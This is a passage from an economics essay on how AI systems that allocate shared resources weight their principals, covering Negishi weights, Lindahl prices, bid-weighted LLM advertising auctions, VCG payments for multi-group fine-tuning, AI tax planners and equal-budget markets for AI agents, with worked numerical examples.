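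Such examples show what is possible but not how common it is. In the example with day and night hours, Alder is by far the largest company, yet even the best lie about its tastes would gain it less than 1 per cent.

### A decision that binds everyone

An AI can give Alder more hours than Cedar, but some decisions have to be the same for both. Suppose the AI also manages a warehouse that the three companies share. Moving deliveries to the night would be worth $900 to Alder but would cost Birch $300 and Cedar $500. Alder has wealth of $70,000, Birch $25,000 and Cedar $5,000, and each has log utility in wealth. The last column of the table converts each company's weighted change in utility into dollars.

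| Company | Wealth | Gain or loss | Change in utility | Change with Negishi weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $70,000 | $900 | 0.0128 | $894.26 |
| Birch | $25,000 | −$300 | −0.0121 | −$301.81 |
| Cedar | $5,000 | −$500 | −0.1054 | −$526.80 |
| Total | | $100 | −0.1047 | $65.65 |

The move slightly raises total welfare under the Negishi weights. It lowers total welfare under equal weights because Cedar loses a tenth of its wealth, which reduces its utility by about eight times as much as the move raises Alder's.

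This decision can depend on η, although the division of hours does not. With Negishi weights recalculated for η = 2, the total falls to about $29. At η = 3 it is about −$9, so the AI would reject the move. An error in estimating η could therefore change the decision.

If the AI approves the move and does nothing else, Cedar is $500 poorer. Cedar never agreed to a trade, so it is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as it would by keeping its endowment. If each company had a right to the existing delivery times, a market would require Alder to pay Birch at least $300 and Cedar at least $500. Alder could pay both amounts and still gain $100. A weighted sum that includes only the effects of the move omits those payments.

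### Personal prices

Buyers in a grain market face the same price and choose different quantities, whereas a shared decision gives everyone the same quantity, so prices have to differ for everyone to be content with it. In a Lindahl equilibrium, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, each person faces a personal price for the shared good, everyone demands the same amount at those prices, and the payments together cover the cost. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) notes that this equilibrium is efficient and lies in the core, meaning that no group could make all its members better off by leaving and spending only its own money.

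*Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) illustrates this with two roommates. Each has 10 free hours and would devote a third of any time budget to cleaning the flat. If they split the work equally, each hour of cleaning takes half an hour of each roommate's time. Both then ask for 6⅔ hours of cleaning in total, or 3⅓ hours each, which is the efficient amount. If each decided separately how much to clean, taking the other's effort as given, they would do only 2 hours each.

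Negishi's condition also applies to this kind of good. The planner provides more of it until the sum of everyone's weighted marginal utilities equals the cost of one more unit. With Negishi weights, each person's weighted marginal utility is the amount she would pay for one more unit, which equals her personal price in a Lindahl equilibrium. But the weights depend on incomes after everyone has paid, so an AI would have to work out the payments and how much to provide together.

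In the warehouse, Alder could pay $840 for the move, $315 to Birch and $525 to Cedar. All three would then want it, because Alder would gain $60, Birch $15 and Cedar $25. Many other payments would also work, because the decision is all or nothing, so the AI would need a further rule for dividing the total gain of $100.

Economists have extended personal prices to choices of this kind. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, prove that an efficient equilibrium exists for choices from any finite list of alternatives when everyone has the same income. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) considers several decisions at once, with a separate price for each person on each issue. People spend "influence", which has no other use. Under a Negishi rule, Alder would have more to spend than Cedar.

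The payments also depend on who owns the right to decide. If Alder already had the right to set delivery times, Birch and Cedar would have to pay it to keep the existing ones. They would offer at most $800, Alder would refuse, and the move would go ahead without compensation, which is the outcome the weighted sum produced. As Krier says of agents that bargain over such rights, "The machinery runs either way", but who ends up richer depends on who holds the rights at the start. An AI that approves the move without payments therefore treats Alder as the owner of the right, whether or not its designer intended this.

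### Why personal prices invite false reports

Someone buying bread in a large market has no reason to pretend she dislikes it, because the price would hardly change. But a personal price depends directly on what a person says she wants, so she has an incentive to misrepresent her preferences. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) traces this problem to the economist Paul Samuelson, who pointed it out for public goods.

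Suppose one of the roommates claims not to care about cleaning. Because the other must then do all of it, only 3⅓ hours get done, half the total if both were honest, and none would get done if both lied. The one who lied has a dirtier flat but 10 free hours instead of 6⅔, and is better off by the equivalent of 4 per cent more cleanliness and free time. The honest one is worse off by about 21 per cent.

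People who expect to lose from a decision are tempted to overstate their losses. Cedar could claim that the move would cost it $600, and Alder would still be willing to pay if Birch asked for only $300. But if Birch also claimed $350, their claims would total $950, and a move that could have benefited everyone would fail.

Krier suggests that such owners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the least it would accept, and software combines the numbers into a single offer. Every owner receives the same price, so overstating one's own minimum risks losing the deal without raising the payment. This might work for hundreds of similar homeowners, but not for the warehouse. Cedar would accept no less than $500, and paying Birch the same would bring the total to at least $1,000, more than the move is worth to Alder. If Birch and Cedar each received the amount they asked for instead, both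 would again have a reason to exaggerate.

Krier also proposes charging people a percentage of whatever value they claim. That discourages exaggeration, but Cedar would also pay the charge on its real loss. Faster negotiation doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, since an AI agent that serves Cedar faithfully has the same incentive.

### Principals who own nothing

Suppose Dana lives next to the warehouse, and night deliveries would wake her. The designer adds her to the list of principals, but she owns none of the companies' resources and has no legal right to quiet. If she owns nothing else either, her Negishi weight is zero. The AI would approve any harm to her that brought Alder a cent, and it would have no reason to avoid harming her even if doing so left the companies no worse off.

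Most people own something, if only their ability to work, as Arrow and Debreu's second theorem assumed. That assumption is less safe if AI can do the same work for less than a person needs to live on. Children, animals and future generations have no income of their own, so a Negishi rule would count their welfare only as far as people with property care about them.

Krier would address part of this problem by giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power to spend as they like, perhaps with extra support for legal and democratic purposes. In the example with 100 hours, the designer could give Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dana 3 hours each and divide the other 88 in proportion to contributions. Alder would get 64.6 hours, Birch 25, Cedar 7.4 and Dana 3. This changes the endowments but not the rule. Dana could sell some of her hours or offer them to the companies in return for quiet nights.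 Krier would settle some community decisions by equal votes instead, which amounts to accepting that willingness to pay is the wrong measure for them.

Somebody has to provide any allowance, and the Negishi rule does not determine its size. The rule also preserves any initial inequality, so a designer who thinks Alder's 70 hours unfair has to correct the endowments before calculating the weights.

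### When the weights go out of date

Suppose a software update makes Cedar's computers five times as productive, so that they provide 25 hours a week instead of 5 and the pool grows to 120. With the old weights and log utility, the AI would give Cedar 5 per cent of the pool, or 6 hours. With weights recalculated for the new endowments, it would give Cedar 25. Under the old weights Cedar would do much better by leaving, so a rule that was attractive to every company at the start is no longer attractive to Cedar.

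Recalculating the weights after every change is sometimes a mistake. If the companies had foreseen an even chance of the update, they could have insured one another against it. In a complete market with log utility, each company's weight would be the average of its shares of the hours in the two cases. Cedar's shares are 5 and 21 per cent, so its fixed weight would be about 13 per cent, and it would receive about 13 hours without the update and 15.5 with it. An AI that recalculated the weights once the result was known would cancel this insurance, even though all three companies had wanted it. Fixed weights are therefore suitable for risks that the principals could trade in advance, but not for events that nobody planned for.

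The AI's own decisions can also make the weights outdated. Suppose it could make a series of changes at the warehouse, each of which again gives Alder $900 and costs Birch $300 and Cedar $500, with no compensation. With the original weights and η = 1, the AI approves the first change and rejects the second, because Cedar's marginal utility has risen as its wealth has fallen. If it recalculates the weights after each change, Cedar's weight shrinks with its wealth, and the AI approves seven changes before it stops, leaving Cedar with $1,500 of its original $5,000.

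## Auctions, inverse-income weights and equal budgets in AI systems

A Negishi rule requires an estimate of each person's utility function and endowment. Several designs for AI systems use simpler information. Some weight people by their bids, some give more weight to people with lower incomes, and some give everyone an equal budget.

### Bidding for the next word

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and draws one at random. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, use this step to let several advertisers write one advertisement together. Each advertiser supplies its own language model, which represents the text it would like, and a single bid. The simpler of their two rules averages the models' probabilities, with the bids as weights:

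q(t) = Σ b_i × p_i(t) / Σ b_i

Here p_i(t) is the probability advertiser i's model gives token t, b_i is that advertiser's bid, and q(t) is the token's probability in the joint text. Suppose an airline wants the next word to be "fly" 80 per cent of the time and "stay" otherwise, while a resort wants "fly" 10 per cent of the time. If the airline bids 3 cents a token and the resort bids 1 cent, the probability that the next word is "fly" is 62.5 per cent.

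An advertiser pays nothing if the same token would have been generated without its bid. If its bid changed the token, it pays the smallest bid that would have changed it. In the example, the airline pays 0.45 cents a token on average and the resort 0.08 cents.

Dütting and colleagues show that the averaging rule minimizes a weighted sum of the advertisers' dissatisfaction. They measure dissatisfaction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They contrast their auction with schemes that combine people's budget proposals without money and treat everyone equally. In the auction, "the weights of our participants are determined by their bids".

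They tested the auction on a modified version of Google's Bard, with two invented brands, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. With the averaging rule, the text mentioned both brands when the airline's bid was between 40 and 75 per cent of the total. At 25 per cent, it mentioned only the resort. A second rule, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, mentioned both brands only when the bids were nearly equal. Under this second rule, a higher bid can move the probabilities away from what the bidder wants, so the payment scheme doesn't work with it.

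The compromise made less sense for two competing hotels. When the bids were close, the averaging rule produced text advertising a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder. Dütting and colleagues expect further training to fix this.

A bid reflects willingness to pay, so it depends on income as well as on how much someone wants the result. Suppose two people with log utility earn $100,000 and $10,000 a year, and each would gain as much utility from having a text written her way as from a 0.1 per cent rise in income. They would bid about $100 and $10, so the poorer person would get 9 per cent of the weight. Under the logarithmic rule, the text did not mention the resort even when the resort had 45 per cent of the bids.

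As with Negishi weights, a dollar counts the same whoever spends it. The auction doesn't require an estimate of anyone's marginal utility of income, because the bids already reflect it. Counting dollars equally matters little between two firms, whose bids depend on the sales they expect. But Dütting and colleagues suggest the auction could also merge models in other contexts. If neighbours used it to write a joint letter to their council, for example, the letter would mostly express the views of the richer ones.

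### Sharing the cost of a fine-tuned model

Payment doesn't have to buy influence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports how many members it has and how highly it rates each possible answer. The provider then trains the model to maximize

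Σ w_i × v_i − penalty

where w_i is the size of group i and v_i is the average rating it gives the model's answers. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the original. Ratings cannot be negative, and each group's ratings must add up to 1 (or, in another version, have a maximum of 1). A group therefore can't gain influence by multiplying all its ratings by ten, and offering more money doesn't help it either.

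A group can still exaggerate its preferences. Suppose a sales team of three people rates brief answers 0.8 and cautious ones 0.2, while a lawyer rates them the other way round. The original model gives each kind half the time. If both groups are honest and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the trained model gives brief answers 77 per cent of the time. If the sales team claims to rate brief answers 1 and cautious ones 0, the share rises to 92 per cent. Sun and colleagues prove that when groups pay nothing, some lie of this kind is profitable under most circumstances.

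Their remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each group for the loss it causes the others, including any increase in the penalty. In the example, the lie raises the total value of the model to the sales team by 0.27 but raises the team's payment by 0.34, so the team does better by telling the truth.

This depends on how Sun and colleagues measure utility. They subtract the payment directly from the value a group gets from the model, so a unit of money is worth the same to every group. If money mattered only half as much to the sales team, the extra payment would reduce its utility by 0.17, and the team would again gain by lying. Its best lie would be to claim six members instead of three, and the model would then give brief answers 95 per cent of the time.

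In general, a group would do best to report its size divided by its marginal utility of income. If every group did so, the provider would intend to weight groups by size but would unknowingly apply Negishi weights to their total utilities. Checking the sizes would prevent this particular lie, but in the model of Sun and colleagues each group's size is private information.

### A tax planner that favours the poor

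A planner can instead give more weight to people with low incomes. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained an AI planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Workers gather wood and stone on a grid, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled builder earns up to three times as much per house as the least skilled. At the start of each tax year, the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is returned to the workers in equal shares. The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error and adapt to each other.

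In this first version, the planner maximized the product of equality and total income. Its tax schedule scored 16 per cent higher than one based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how people respond to taxes. The researchers used inverse-income weights only to evaluate the results. In a test with human participants, the AI's schedule did about as well as Saez's on equality and total income, and better on inverse-income-weighted welfare.

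In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) also trained planners to maximize a sum of workers' utilities, each weighted in inverse proportion to the worker's income. A worker's utility is an isoelastic function of her coins, with η = 0.23, minus the disutility of her labour. The table compares these weights with two alternatives when one worker has ten times as many coins as another.

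| Weights | Richer worker's weight relative to the poorer's | Value of a coin to the poorer worker relative to one to the richer |
|---|---|---|
| Negishi | 1.7 | 1 |
| Equal | 1 | 1.7 |
| Inverse-income | 0.1 | 17 |

Marginal utility falls very slowly at η = 0.23, so most of the planner's concern for the poor comes from the weights. An equal-weight planner with η = 1.23, close to the 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommended for the UK, would value coins in the same proportions. The two planners would still treat work differently, because inverse-income weights also make an hour of a poor worker's labour count for more.

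Compared with Saez's schedule, the planner's raised weighted welfare by over 8 per cent with four workers and by 2 per cent with ten. The two schedules were nearly the same in a simpler economy with one period and no trade, where the assumptions behind Saez's formula hold.

Trade explains part of the difference. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest workers, who lived by selling these, earned less. The formula leaves out such effects. It also leaves out timing, though high earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates. In the four-worker economy, the AI's schedule had its highest rates on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real-world policy.

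Weights that depend on current income can also lead a planner to reject a change that benefits one person and harms nobody, which fixed positive weights would not do. Suppose one worker has 10 coins and another has 200, and leave labour aside. If the richer worker gets ten more coins and nothing else changes, the planner's total falls from 9.64 to 9.63, because her weight falls by enough to more than cancel the rise in her utility.

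Later projects replaced the trained neural networks with language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses one as the tax planner and reports greater equality without much loss of productivity. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) use language models for both the planner and the workers. They simulate 100 workers with written biographies, such as an entrepreneur who resents high taxes, and match the workers' skills to US income data. The planner again weights each worker's utility by one over income.

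In the paper's main comparison, the language model's tax schedule raised weighted welfare 93 per cent above its level under current US federal rates. A schedule that the paper calls Saez's raised it by 114 per cent, but that schedule came from a search around the language model's solution. In one economy where three workers could vote for the planner, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility.

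These percentages are hard to read as gains in well-being because the formula that Karten and colleagues print does not scale the weights to sum to one, as Zheng and colleagues do. Without taxes, if everybody worked half as many hours and earned half as much, the weights would double while utility fell by less than half for any realistic η, so the weighted total would rise. Karten and colleagues report that the total amount of work held steady, so the planner may not have raised the total this way.

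*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) criticizes the AI Economist more broadly, arguing that its advantage over Saez's formula depends on the social welfare function the researchers chose and on people not responding to tax in ways the simulation leaves out, such as emigrating.

### The same budget for everyone

A designer can also keep the market and change people's budgets instead of changing the weights. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency in a world where AI agents trade on people's behalf. The agents would use this currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue.

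The idea of using an auction with equal budgets as a model of fair division comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result should pass what Dworkin called the envy test, meaning nobody would prefer another person's bundle, including any unspent money, to her own. Economists call the outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It passes the test because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it.

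Tomašev and colleagues give the example of two users whose agents want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. The agent that gives way receives currency from the other and can spend it on something its user cares about more. If the agents have equal budgets, the payment depends on how important the holiday is to each user compared with her other requests. With ordinary money, the payment would also depend on which user was richer.

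Equal budgets change the market's starting point, but the market still determines the welfare weights, as in Negishi's theorem, so those weights need not be equal.

### The Eisenberg–Gale program

When buyers have fixed budgets, a computer can find the market outcome without searching for weights. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) defines equilibrium in such a market much as Arrow and Debreu did, but with budgets in place of endowments and without firms. Eisenberg and Gale showed in 1959 that one can find it by maximizing

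Σ B_i × ln u_i

subject to the supply of each good, where B_i is the budget of person i and u_i is her utility. *Matching Markets* (2021) states the result for linear utilities, where each unit of a good adds a fixed amount. Every solution is then an equilibrium and every equilibrium is a solution, and all equilibria have the same prices and give each person the same utility. The method also works for other concave utility functions if doubling a person's bundle doubles her utility.

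To see why it works, let v_ij be the value to person i of a unit of good j. One more unit raises the objective by B_i × v_ij / u_i. At the best allocation, this equals the shadow price p_j for every good she receives and is no higher than p_j for any other good. Rearranging gives the condition in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017):

v_ij / p_j = u_i / B_i

The left side is the value she gets per dollar spent on good j. It is the same for everything she buys, and no other good offers more, so she is choosing as a shopper would. Her bundle costs exactly B_i. Her marginal utility of income is u_i/B_i, so her Negishi weight is B_i/u_i.

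The budgets thus serve as weights on the logarithms of utility, and the program calculates the weights on utility itself. This is much easier than finding an equilibrium in general, because a budget in money doesn't change with prices, whereas the value of Ana's grain does.

Suppose A and B share an AI that is available for 10 hours in the day and 10 at night. A values a day hour at 2 and a night hour at 1, while B values a day hour at 1 and a night hour at 2. The table shows the market outcome for three ways of dividing $10 between A and B.

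| Budgets of A and B | Price of a day hour and a night hour | A receives | B receives | Utilities of A and B | Negishi weights, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | $0.50 and $0.50 | 10 day | 10 night | 20 and 20 | 1 to 1 |
| $6 and $4 | $0.60 and $0.40 | 10 day | 10 night | 20 and 20 | 1.5 to 1 |
| $9 and $1 | $0.67 and $0.33 | 10 day, 7 night | 3 night | 27 and 6 | 2 to 1 |

With equal budgets, each would value the other's bundle at only 10, so neither envies the other. Making A richer changes the prices but not the hours each gets, until A has more than twice B's budget and starts to buy night hours. At $9 to $1, B would value A's bundle at 24 and its own at 6, so B would envy A.

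In the last row, the weights alone don't determine the division. With weights of 2 to 1, the planner values a night hour at 2 × 1 = 2 if A gets it and at 1 × 2 = 2 if B does, so any division of the night hours gives the same total as long as A has all the day hours. Only the budgets determine how many B gets, because B can buy 3 night hours with $1. An AI that knew the correct Negishi weights but not the budgets could give B nothing. The Eisenberg–Gale program avoids this tie because the logarithm makes each extra hour worth less to the person who gets it.

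As with the Negishi rule, the scale of people's reports doesn't affect the program's solution, because multiplying all of A's values by ten only adds a constant to the objective. *Stochastic Online Fisher Markets* (2022) describes the objective as a budget-weighted geometric mean of utilities. With equal budgets, this is closely related to Nash social welfare.

### Bargaining with unequal purses

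Other proposals for markets of AI agents mostly leave people's wealth as it is. *The Coasean Singularity?* examines how digital markets would change if agents made search and negotiation easier. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) addresses a problem that easier negotiation doesn't solve. One agent must often accept a loss now in return for a larger gain later, and the other may fail to deliver once it has what it wanted. The paper lets agents built on language models negotiate binding contracts with one another and tests the effect on a new set of bargaining tasks.

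Such agents should agree only to deals that benefit both sides, but the terms can still favour the rich. Krier concedes that "wealth influences willingness to pay" and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute. The farmer accepts a low price because he needs cash now, but his acceptance doesn't make the sale efficient.

Krier hopes that agents will help poor people to bargain together. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately join up and name a single price. That would overcome the difficulty of organizing, but not the difference in wealth. If each resident would accept $50 in a poor district but want $5,000 in a rich one, the joint prices would be $500,000 and $50 million. The factory would still choose the poor district, although the residents there would at least receive some compensation.

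Equal budgets in a separate currency would remove this difference in spending power, but they would not make the agents equally good at bargaining. *Project Deal* describes a one-week experiment in December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with stronger models got better prices, and those with weaker ones did not notice that they were losing out. This was a small trial in one office, but it is direct evidence that equal budgets do not guarantee equal bargaining power.

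*Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which people may be unequal: whether they have an AI agent, how good it is, and how many they have. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, a basic agent for everybody and a system of credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar ability. It argues that a solution is unlikely to come easily. It also points out that agents could reduce another inequality, the power that online platforms have over their users.

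The form of the market matters too. The employees' agents haggled over each price, which rewards skill in negotiation. If a computer calculated one set of prices from everyone's reported values, as in the Eisenberg–Gale program, there would be no haggling, but a better agent could still help its user by judging more accurately what she wants. Tomašev and colleagues add that more capable agents may bid more effectively or do more with the resources they win.

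### Needs, recipients and resale

Equal budgets do not account for unequal needs. Suppose two users with equal budgets share 20 hours of computing. One is blind, and her agent needs two hours for tasks that the other user's agent completes in one, because it has to describe every image. Each user gets 10 hours, so the blind user gets half as much done. Her utility from any number of hours is half the other user's, but rescaling a user's utility does not change the Eisenberg–Gale allocation, so her need affects it no more than exaggerating her utility would. For equal results, she would need 13⅓ hours and the other user 6⅔, so her budget would have to be twice the other user's.

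Maximizing an equal-weight sum of completed tasks would leave her even worse off, because it would give every hour to the faster agent. Dworkin proposed dealing with disability separately, through an imaginary insurance market in which people choose cover before knowing whether they will need it. A designer who followed this approach would have to estimate how much cover people would buy and add the payout to the disabled person's budget.

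Somebody must also decide who receives a budget. Giving one to each company treats a firm of 1,000 people the same as a firm of one person, while giving one to each employee leaves out customers and neighbours. Tomašev and colleagues note that the auction assumes everyone takes part, so people who have no agent, or don't want one to trade for them, would need another arrangement.

A user might also pretend to be several people. *Matching Markets* shows that a buyer gains nothing by dividing her budget between two identical buyers, since together they receive what she would have received alone. But if every new account comes with a new budget, a user can gain by opening more accounts. In the example with day and night hours, if A has one account with $5 and B opens three, B would have $15 and could buy 2.5 of A's 10 day hours as well as all the night hours. Equal budgets therefore require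 a reliable way to check who is behind each account.

Resale can make budgets unequal even if everyone starts with the same amount. Suppose A and B each receive $5 in credits, but B is poor and sells A $4 of them for cash. Their budgets are now $9 and $1, and B ends up with 3 night hours instead of 10. B presumably preferred the cash, so the sale is an improvement if the aim was to make people better off by their own standards, but it defeats the aim of guaranteeing everyone a share of computing power.

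Tomašev and colleagues expect people to be able to exchange an agent currency for ordinary money to some extent, since a market with no connection to the rest of the economy would be useless. They want regulation to stop these exchanges from defeating the currency's purpose. A ban on selling credits would not be enough, because B could spend all its credits on night hours and sell those to A instead.
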